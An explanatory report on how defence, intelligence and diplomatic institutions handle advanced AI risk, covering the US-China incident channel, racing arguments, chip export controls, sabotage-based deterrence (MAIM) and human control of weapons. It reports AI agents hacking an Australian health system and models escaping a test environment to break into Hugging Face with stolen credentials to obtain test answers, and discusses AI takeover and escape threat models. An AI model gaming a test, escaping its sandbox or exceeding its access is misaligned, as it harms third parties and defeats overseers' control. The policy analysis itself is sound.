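# The role of military and diplomatic institutions in managing advanced AI risk

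## The institutions, the risks and the tools of statecraft

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Earlier that week, the Australian government disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) run by the American company OpenAI had hacked into an Australian health system in June. OpenAI did not notice the hack until August, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026).

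If the target had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether the hack was a malfunction or an attack. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Channel 4 News that the two governments need some way to convince each other that agents acted on their own and nobody ordered the hack. Judging a rival's intentions is the ordinary work of soldiers, intelligence officers and diplomats, which is a large part of why they now deal with AI. The other reason is that they use it themselves. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can find flaws in software and draft intelligence reports, so armed forces want them and worry about what a rival will do with them.

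### The term "super intelligence"

The two governments used different terms to announce the same channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to "SI incidents", while the Chinese list of results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US executive branch's official term for artificial intelligence since President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026.

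The order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but kept the definition already in US law, according to its full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. That definition, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. This would include a spam filter. Among AI researchers, "superintelligence" has long meant a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every intellectual domain, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that Trump was taking over an existing term of art.

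The overlap makes some official statements easy to misread. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. Kratsios was talking about AI in general, using the word Trump had introduced to the General Assembly the day before, but anyone who knows only the technical sense would take this as a refusal to control machines smarter than humans. The legal meaning could still change, because the order also gave Kratsios sixty days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list has "AI" throughout.

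### Who does what

Six kinds of institution have some part in managing the risks of advanced AI. Their legal powers differ a good deal, and the institutions with the most technical knowledge of frontier models have some of the weakest powers.

| Institution | Its work on AI | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Buys and uses AI; writes the rules for its own forces | Its own personnel, by order; its suppliers, through contracts |
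| Signals and intelligence agencies | Intercept communications, estimate what rivals are building, help protect government networks | Some access to data under national law; no general power over how firms train models |
| Foreign ministry | Negotiates agreements and keeps channels open to rivals | Can commit the state, often only with a legislature's consent |
| UN disarmament forums | Debate norms and draft treaties | Nothing without the consent of states |
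| Treaty inspectorates | Check sites and materials that a treaty covers | Entry to sites in states that have accepted inspection |
| AI security institutes | Test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Very little; they depend mostly on developers' cooperation |

The best-known international inspection bodies are the International Atomic Energy Agency, which accounts for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Neither has a mandate over AI, and no treaty has created a body that does. The UN forum that has spent the most time on AI is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, where delegates work by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a text. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

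AI security institutes are the newest of these institutions. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are both part of civilian departments, and neither licenses models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that widened federal oversight of advanced systems and asked developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

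In practice, governments do not follow the table. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed for the incident channel in the talks before the summit, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In October Trump put the country's intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the defence secretary among its members and the Pentagon's head of research among its vice-chairs. Intelligence agencies had already been seeking a larger part in evaluating advanced models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

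None of this gives the security agencies control of the technology. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave risk management mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. One question in the task force's charter is whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government at all.

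### Four risks that officials run together

Before the two presidents met again in November, Bessent said he expected the sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him and lists hacking, bioweapons, runaway agents, military use and mass surveillance together as concerns. These problems have different causes. Testing a model before release may reveal that it can help build a weapon, but it does much less to stop an officer from believing a bad report. Four risks in particular need to be separated.

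The most familiar risk is deliberate misuse, in which an AI system helps a person who wants to do harm. The standard example comes from the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who expects in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that terrorist groups and rogue states will try to use openly available models to develop biological weapons. He offers no case of this having happened. Police and intelligence agencies would normally be responsible for this risk, since the main task is finding the people involved, while AI security institutes can measure how much a given model would help those people.

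Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop or correct. It can happen even when nobody wants to cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. The models used stolen credentials and a chain of software flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026).

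Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the label. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argues that people are mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy in a system doing the task it was given. She has a point about the task, since OpenAI had asked for the highest possible score on a hacking test. But the definition used here depends on what the operators intended and whether they could step in. OpenAI had not authorised an attack on another company, and it was Hugging Face that detected the breach, which by Rogoff's account had gone unnoticed for days. The case therefore fits the definition without assuming that the system was malicious. The developer is the first to be responsible for this risk, with an AI security institute as outside examiner. Once agents cross a border, responsibility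 passes to the foreign ministry.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Military use of AI can cause it even when everyone involved is following orders. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to prepare an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces got ready to intercept it. Officials called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to a CNN investigation summarised in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

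Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that talk of rogue AI has drowned out this episode, in which the model worked under direct human supervision. His larger claim, that it could have led to human extinction, is hard to support on the available evidence, because CNN relied on four anonymous sources and people caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. The reporting does support a near miss between two nuclear powers, with no escaped agent or malicious intent. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue more generally that present systems can speed up a crisis, flood leaders with information and amplify their existing blind spots. Defence ministries are responsible for this risk because they decide which tools an analyst may use and who checks the result. Foreign ministries help by keeping lines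 of communication open in a crisis.

Racing creates instability in another way, even if no particular system fails, because each side hurries or skips checks for fear that the other will get there first. Clayton expressed this fear when he took up his post, saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that a country in the lead can better deal with the dangers, including those nobody has yet identified. Rogoff thinks the opposite, that safety slips as speed becomes the priority. The cut from 90 days of pre-release access to about 30 is the sort of trade-off he means, although Defense One presented it as a concession to business, so rivalry with China may explain only part of it.

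No ministry is naturally responsible for managing the race to build advanced AI. Presidents and party leaders set the pace, and diplomats can negotiate a slower one only when their leaders want it. Clayton's task force has instructions both to secure the American lead and to report on the risks, so the same officials must assess a danger that their work to secure the lead may increase.

The risks can also make one another worse. If an AI agent ran out of control in a Chinese power grid and Beijing mistook it for an American attack, the incident could escalate within hours. A government that believes it is in a race would be quicker to make that mistake.

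### Weapons with AI in them, and models that soldiers also use

Most military AI policy began with weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on the subject, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was substantially revised in 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and senior officials must review many of them. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed much the same class of weapons since 2014.

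Rules of this kind assume a familiar procurement process. Suppose a navy wants a missile that recognises a certain type of warship. The defence ministry specifies what the missile's seeker must do, a contractor builds it, and testers check it against the specification before any ship carries it. The ministry controls the design and can usually say in advance what the weapon is for.

None of this covers the chatbot in the Chinese ship case, which was a general-purpose model doing office work. It did not select a target or fire a weapon, so a rule about autonomous weapons did not apply to it, yet its mistake started a military operation.

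Private firms make the choices about such models that a ministry would make about a weapon, including which requests the model will refuse. In July, while Hugging Face was under attack, safety guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help in analysing the intrusion, and the company turned to a Chinese model instead, the Los Angeles Times reports. A defence ministry that relies on a commercial model could face the same obstacle in a crisis, unless its contract already covers such requests.

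The same model also serves civilians. America.gov, a public website that answers questions about government services, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Pentagon has offered Gemini to its own staff since December 2025. Officials call this dual-use technology, an old label for technology with both civilian and military uses, but less now separates the two uses. A chemical plant needs some refitting before it can make nerve agent, whereas a Pentagon analyst and a passport applicant can use the same software.

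Developers find out much of what a model can do only after they have trained it, and this is the hardest feature of AI to fit into the older rules. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they escaped, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could see the full extent of that ability. There was no specification to check the result against, and the test itself proved dangerous. Pre-release access therefore matters a great deal to security agencies, because it gives them a few weeks to learn what a model can do before everyone else has it.

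### Four tools, applied to one training run

Governments facing these risks use tools they developed for earlier weapons. The names of these tools are easy to confuse, so it helps to apply them all to one imaginary case. A state learns from satellite pictures and chip purchases that its rival is about to start a training run (the computation that produces a new model) ten times larger than any before it.

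Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the action's benefit. The worried state might warn that it will cut off chip supplies or sabotage the data centre if the training run goes ahead. It doesn't need the rival's agreement, but it must be able to see the run and make the rival believe the threat.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. Here the rival might announce the run in advance, say roughly what it is for, and name an official to call if something goes wrong, but it would still carry out the run at full size. The US–China incident channel is a confidence-building measure because it doesn't require either country to build less.

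In arms control, rivals accept mutual limits on developing, holding or using a military capability. Both states might agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation, and the planned training run would then have to shrink or stop. The limit would also apply to the worried state's own companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the November talks that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

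Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors might visit the data centre, or meters might record how much power it draws. The satellite pictures at the start of the story were ordinary intelligence because there was no agreement yet to check them against. After a treaty, the same pictures could serve as verification. Even good checks would cover only part of what the worried state wants to know. A power meter can help show how large the training run was, but not what the finished model can do.

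## Threat assessment, racing and deterrence

A threat assessment estimates what a rival can do and what it intends to do. Analysts can judge much of a rival's conventional strength by counting its tanks and missiles. Counting helps less with AI, because a new model may change a rival's abilities within months. With AI, a state may also lose control of its own system, a danger that analysts could mostly ignore in older assessments. Official documents differ most in how much weight they give that danger.

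### What defence and security officials have written

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent Pentagon leaders a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it he ordered the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He called military AI a race, and at one point an "AI arms race", in which "speed wins". He launched seven flagship projects. One will develop AI agents to help run battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another gives leading commercial models to the department's three million soldiers and civilians. He wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release.

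Hegseth's memorandum addresses the risks of AI itself in one sentence, which says the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a system to pursue what its operators intend, but in a memorandum it can also mean agreement between departments. If he meant it in the researchers' sense, he knowingly accepted some risk of loss of control in exchange for speed. Otherwise, he did not address that risk.

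Hegseth's other orders also favour speed. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. In the unclassified text, he assumed there was a threat but did not name a rival, estimate any rival's abilities or discuss how a conflict could escalate.

The main Chinese statement on military AI is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). In it, the ministry asked countries, and major powers in particular, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It wanted weapons to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time, and it warned against using immature technology. It also opposed "overstretching the notion of national security",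 a complaint about foreign limits on technology trade.

The foreign ministry does not command the army, and Chinese officers have written about AI in a different tone. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the commission that runs the armed forces. Liu called adopting AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. American planners who read Liu will discount the position paper, and Chinese planners will discount American talk of responsible use for the same reason after reading Hegseth.

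Chinese civilian regulators have planned for loss of control since 2024. In that year's national safety framework, they said they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In the third version, from September 2026, regulators warned that AI had already shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

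青原 (2026) went further in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), an essay published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. It also says that automated command systems shorten the time for decisions, so an algorithm's error can quickly widen a conflict. The essay is not an order to the army, and its proposals are modest. It recommends cooperating first on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leaving harder subjects until trust has grown.

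Chinese officials also see American models as a threat, but they may still think that Americans are exploiting the danger. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. When the heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace that month, the state newspaper China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

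NATO's rules address loss of control through an engineering requirement. Its first AI strategy, which the United States and the other allies adopted in 2021, contains six principles of responsible use. One of these, governability, requires that people can detect unintended behaviour in a system and switch the system off when it occurs. The principle applies to each system separately and does not cover what to do if a rival abandons such checks to move faster.

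A study by RAND Europe (2024), part of the American research organisation RAND, offers British defence planners a broader method. Its framework covers everything from peace to nuclear crisis and includes effects on society and the economy as well as on weapons. Analysts weigh the weaknesses AI brings against its strengths to judge how it affects a country's *potential* for advantage. An army that fields an unreliable model before its rival does could therefore end up at a disadvantage.

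### The argument for racing

When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). An executive order he signed in November 2025 compared the urgency of the task to that of the Manhattan Project.

The case for racing holds only if four premises are all true: advanced AI gives a decisive advantage, a rival will build it regardless, a lead can be kept, and a lead makes the leader safer.

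#### Advanced AI gives a decisive advantage

A state with a decisive advantage could dominate every other state, including nuclear powers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a defence against nuclear missiles. They think the most likely route to such an advantage is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one.

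In the RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that any such moment will come. He expects many small steps, with AI strong in some fields and weak in others. Even a brilliant discovery needs validation, and new equipment needs manufacturing. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to a single finish line.

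Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments cannot stake their security on the hope that AI companies, most of which are planning for recursion, are wrong about it. Events support their view of how fast AI will progress. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who was head of safety at the US government's AI testing body until 2026, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research the way it already has mathematics. But a missile shield, unlike a mathematical proof, requires building and testing interceptors. Mazarr may therefore be wrong about the pace of research and still right that military power will follow more slowly.

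#### A rival will build it regardless

Plenty of evidence suggests that China will keep building powerful AI. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (roughly, "From technological change to global governance"), the Chinese commentator Zhou Li concludes that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing (周, 2026). Zhou points to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July and which ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. The Korea Times reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, thinks Chinese developers may still be too far behind to face the risks that worry Americans, and that he suggested they might need to speed up to experience them.

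The word "regardless" is the weak part of the premise, because a state that races mainly out of fear of its rival would have less reason to race if the rival slowed down. Researchers at RAND have compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the value of each outcome to one state.

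| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 6 | 0 |
| It races | 10 | 3 |

Each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (10 instead of 6) or races (3 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. The premise is true with these values.

If any race has a chance *p* of ending in a loss of control that leaves both states with nothing, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). This exceeds the 6 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 40 per cent. Above that level, a state does best to match its rival, whether that means holding back or racing. Each state's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so reassurance becomes valuable. RAND's researchers also allow that the two governments could decide that the risks of speed outweigh the benefits of being first.

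The usual objection to restraint, that nobody can check whether a rival is really holding back, is serious, but it supports better verification as much as it supports racing. Chinese experts also do not seem to feel cornered at present. According to Mazarr, most reports find that they regard the competition as gradual and see no moment of strategic defeat approaching.

#### A lead can be held

Rogoff argues that if China can eventually copy or steal every major American breakthrough, a permanent race is likely to end in disaster. Hendrycks and Khoja, who worry more about a runaway leader, also call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax. Hegseth's 30-day rule calls for fast adoption of public models, but a rival's officers may be able to use the same models, so the rule gives a lead in habits and training more than in technology.

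Defenders of the premise can answer that a small lead would grow as AI improved itself. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI helps to build better AI. That would hold only if the leading laboratory kept its methods secret while it pulled ahead and its rival lacked the computing power to follow. Governments try to limit rivals' computing power with export controls.

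#### A lead makes the leader safer

Jay Clayton relied on this premise when he took charge of Trump's task force. A careful version of the premise is that a leader who is a year ahead can use some of that time for testing, but not if a rival is close behind.

However, the leader may lose control of its own system. People would supervise AI least during recursion, the same period that would produce the lead. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 per cent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This is one expert's judgment, and he hopes for a more careful path, but it is above the 40 per cent at which the choice in the table changes.

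Defenders of racing can reply that China losing control of an AI system would be just as dangerous for Americans, who would have even less influence over it. This argument holds only if the American side uses its lead to improve safety. Hegseth's memorandum directs the Pentagon to do the opposite, treating tests as a source of delay and delay as the greater risk.

Pursuing a complete lead also creates a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and they respond in kind. A state that thinks it is about to fall permanently behind has the most reason to do something drastic. Trying to complete the lead would therefore be dangerous, even if the lead might protect the state that achieved it.

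The case for racing for dominance assumes that a state can both gain a decisive lead and supervise the AI it is building, and these premises are hard to reconcile. If progress is sudden enough to give one state a decisive lead, that state will be least able to supervise its AI, while progress slow enough to supervise gives rivals time to catch up. This problem weakens the case for keeping pace with a rival much less than the case for racing for dominance.

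### Denying a rival the chips

Governments can try to hold a lead by withholding what a rival needs, which security scholars call denial. Denial limits a rival's capabilities rather than using threats to influence its decisions. The obvious target is the specialised chips that developers use to train and run frontier models.

The United States had restricted chip sales to China for several years, but Chinese laboratories could still rent time on American-designed chips in data centres abroad. To limit this, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to have a US licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

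The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That would substantially delay one of China's best laboratories but not stop its work, and it would give Chinese officials another reason to fund domestic chips.

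Denial also affects diplomacy. The *Qiushi* essay by 青原, published three days before the rule took effect, argues that repeated rounds of unilateral export controls have lowered trust between the major powers and made it hard to advance cooperation on military AI, the sharing of open-source models and joint risk assessment. The party has an obvious interest in blaming Washington, however, and the two governments have kept talking, with Beijing agreeing to the incident channel in September after years of such controls.

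American export controls on chips may limit what talks with China can achieve. Chinese state media already present American safety proposals as attempts to keep China behind, and each new control makes that claim more believable. An American official might answer that Washington can trade the controls for concessions, and that Beijing will offer more while it needs chips. But this works only if Washington is willing to lift the controls, which is difficult if their purpose is a permanent lead.

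### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Export controls do not affect a rival's existing data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that targets those data centres. Hendrycks wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense.

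Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it keeps control of the AI, it can dominate its rival; if it loses control, the AI endangers everybody. The rival therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. The builder can foresee this, so it does not try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

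The sabotage would escalate in steps. Agents might first secretly spoil a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers, and only as a last resort destroy the data centre with missiles or bombs. The lower steps have precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

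Hendrycks and colleagues think states will drift towards threats of this kind even if nobody adopts them as policy. To make the situation more stable, they want governments to explain their escalation ladders, discuss red lines and allow some inspection. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Whether this would deter anyone depends on four conditions.

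MAIM depends on states being able to detect a rival's bid for superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents allow. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies will readily watch foreign laboratories, and that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily. They add that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a strategy of early sabotage depends on good information more than most strategies do. OpenAI itself was slow to notice the Australian hack, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know less about a laboratory than the laboratory does.

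Deterrence by sabotage also requires that the sabotage work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to easier targets, such as poorly secured laboratories and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. They are probably right about the present, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and cyber defence could make covert sabotage impossible. A government could then threaten only missile strikes, and would have to choose between accepting its rival's project and starting a war.

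A threat of sabotage deters only if it persuades the builder to stop. In an earlier RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and a colleague observed that a state would lose about as much by giving up its programme as it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid the attack. Mazarr adds that a builder who finishes before the attack could use the new system to block it. Wildeford is similarly sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country can get far enough ahead to provoke sabotage.

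Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These benefits are real, but they amount to slowing a bid for dominance, which is less than preventing one.

Finally, retaliation must stay limited, and the published defence of MAIM is weakest on this point. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts first. The victim may still retaliate. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China, Russia and the United States all have them.

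Hegseth's strategy increases the risk that Washington would mistake an attack meant to stop one company's training run for an attempt to disable American forces before a war. He plans to draw on private investment in data centres to supply the Pentagon's computing, and to put AI agents into battle management. Separating military computing from frontier training would reduce the risk, but it would also give up some of the speed Hegseth wants.

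### A missile launch and an AI project

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket within about a minute of launch, radar can then confirm its path, and a missile fired between the United States and Russia takes roughly half an hour to arrive. Officers may misread the signals, but whether missiles are coming is a question with a definite answer.

Errors in threat assessment are easier to correct when officers can check a warning against other evidence. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

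The main red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is fully autonomous AI research, which may be hard to detect from outside. Suppose AI agents do 60 per cent of a laboratory's research in March, 80 per cent in June and 95 per cent in September. The laboratory has not crossed the line, and it may look the same in all three months, with the same buildings and similar electricity use. A rival's analysts could estimate its computing power and still not know how much of the research people do. Their government could attack in June, when the laboratory may never cross the line, or wait until it is sure, when it may be too late.

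A suspicion of secret AI research can last for years, whereas a false missile warning ends when no missile arrives. The accused state has no simple way to disprove the suspicion, and later events may not settle it. The RAND critics therefore expect each side to study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because the uncertainty is about how bad an attack must be, and a blackout would be obvious to everyone. With AI research, two governments could agree on the line and still disagree about whether anyone had crossed it.

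MAIM also differs from Cold War deterrence in how long leaders can wait before acting. Both Cold War powers kept missiles on submarines that could survive a first strike, so a leader who doubted a warning could wait and retaliate later. Mazarr thinks MAIM does the opposite, rewarding whoever strikes before the danger is certain. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it unfair to judge a strategy of prevention by the standards of retaliation. They also think recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, while another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks.

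If it does take years, governments would have time to ask questions before acting, but they would still need believable answers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, writing that minimal MAIM needs no treaty but that its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The threat of sabotage is supposed to push rivals towards inspection, and it is most dangerous when there is no inspection.

### Resilience in place of sabotage

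Several RAND researchers would rather prepare a country to survive a rival's lead in AI than threaten to destroy that lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States harden its AI industry against attack and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that it can withstand the transition to AGI however it unfolds, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, extends the idea to accidents. He argues that a country benefits from AI only to the extent that its gains exceed its losses from failures and misuse.

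Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each improves its intelligence gathering and keeps investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Each would also protect its data centres by dispersing them, hiding some and defending the rest.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect hiding and hardening data centres to backfire, since an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would bring panic. Beijing could not easily tell whether Washington had hidden a data centre to protect it or to conceal a bid for dominance. Under their own plan, however, each government would have to leave its most valuable industry open to attack by its main rival, and no government is likely to accept that for long.

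The choice between them depends largely on how fast AI progress turns into military power. If this happens gradually, Mazarr's approach is safer, because neither side has to fear losing everything by missing one warning. He accepts that a single sharp threshold, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues expect, could change this because one side might then face the prospect of strategic defeat.

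## Human control over weapons and nuclear decisions

The American and Chinese governments distrust each other's AI programmes, but both say that people must stay in control of military AI. They can agree partly because "human control" can refer to very different arrangements, some of which leave a person with little to decide.

### Approval, supervision and preset limits

Human control requires that a person make, or be able to effectively override, a decision to use force. For example, a warship's computer might be able to track incoming missiles and shoot them down. Under *approval*, the computer recommends a shot and fires only if an officer agrees. Under *supervision*, it fires on its own while an officer watches and can stop it. Under *preset limits*, the captain decides in advance where, when and at what kinds of object it may fire, then switches it on and has no part in the individual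 shots. Military writers describe the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that these phrases are not agreed legal categories.

Governments disagree most about preset limits. A ship's captain who turns on a computer-controlled weapon within such limits has decided to use force, but without knowing exactly what the computer will hit. That uncertainty hardly matters in an empty sea during a missile attack, but it matters a great deal under an airline route. Preset limits therefore provide human control only to the extent that the captain can predict what the system will do once it is on.

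Human control over a weapon can depend as much on the orders its operators follow as on its engineering. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, as having an operator "on the loop". Yet the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each strike, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). An army could change its procedures so that the operator supervised such a drone instead of approving each strike, and observers could not detect the change by watching it fly.

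In some attacks, it is unclear whether the operators approved the strike or only set limits on it. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Outlook India, found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that its onboard AI had then picked the exact target, probably some propane tanks. Whether the operators approved this strike depends on how precisely one thinks a person must choose the target.

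American rules raise the same problem. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. One permitted group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator selected those tanks and whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible for a mistake.

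### What the Pentagon requires

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. According to Just Security, the US government has said since at least 2016 that the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately vague because the right level varies with the situation. A person can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without steering it or approving each shot, so preset limits can satisfy the directive.

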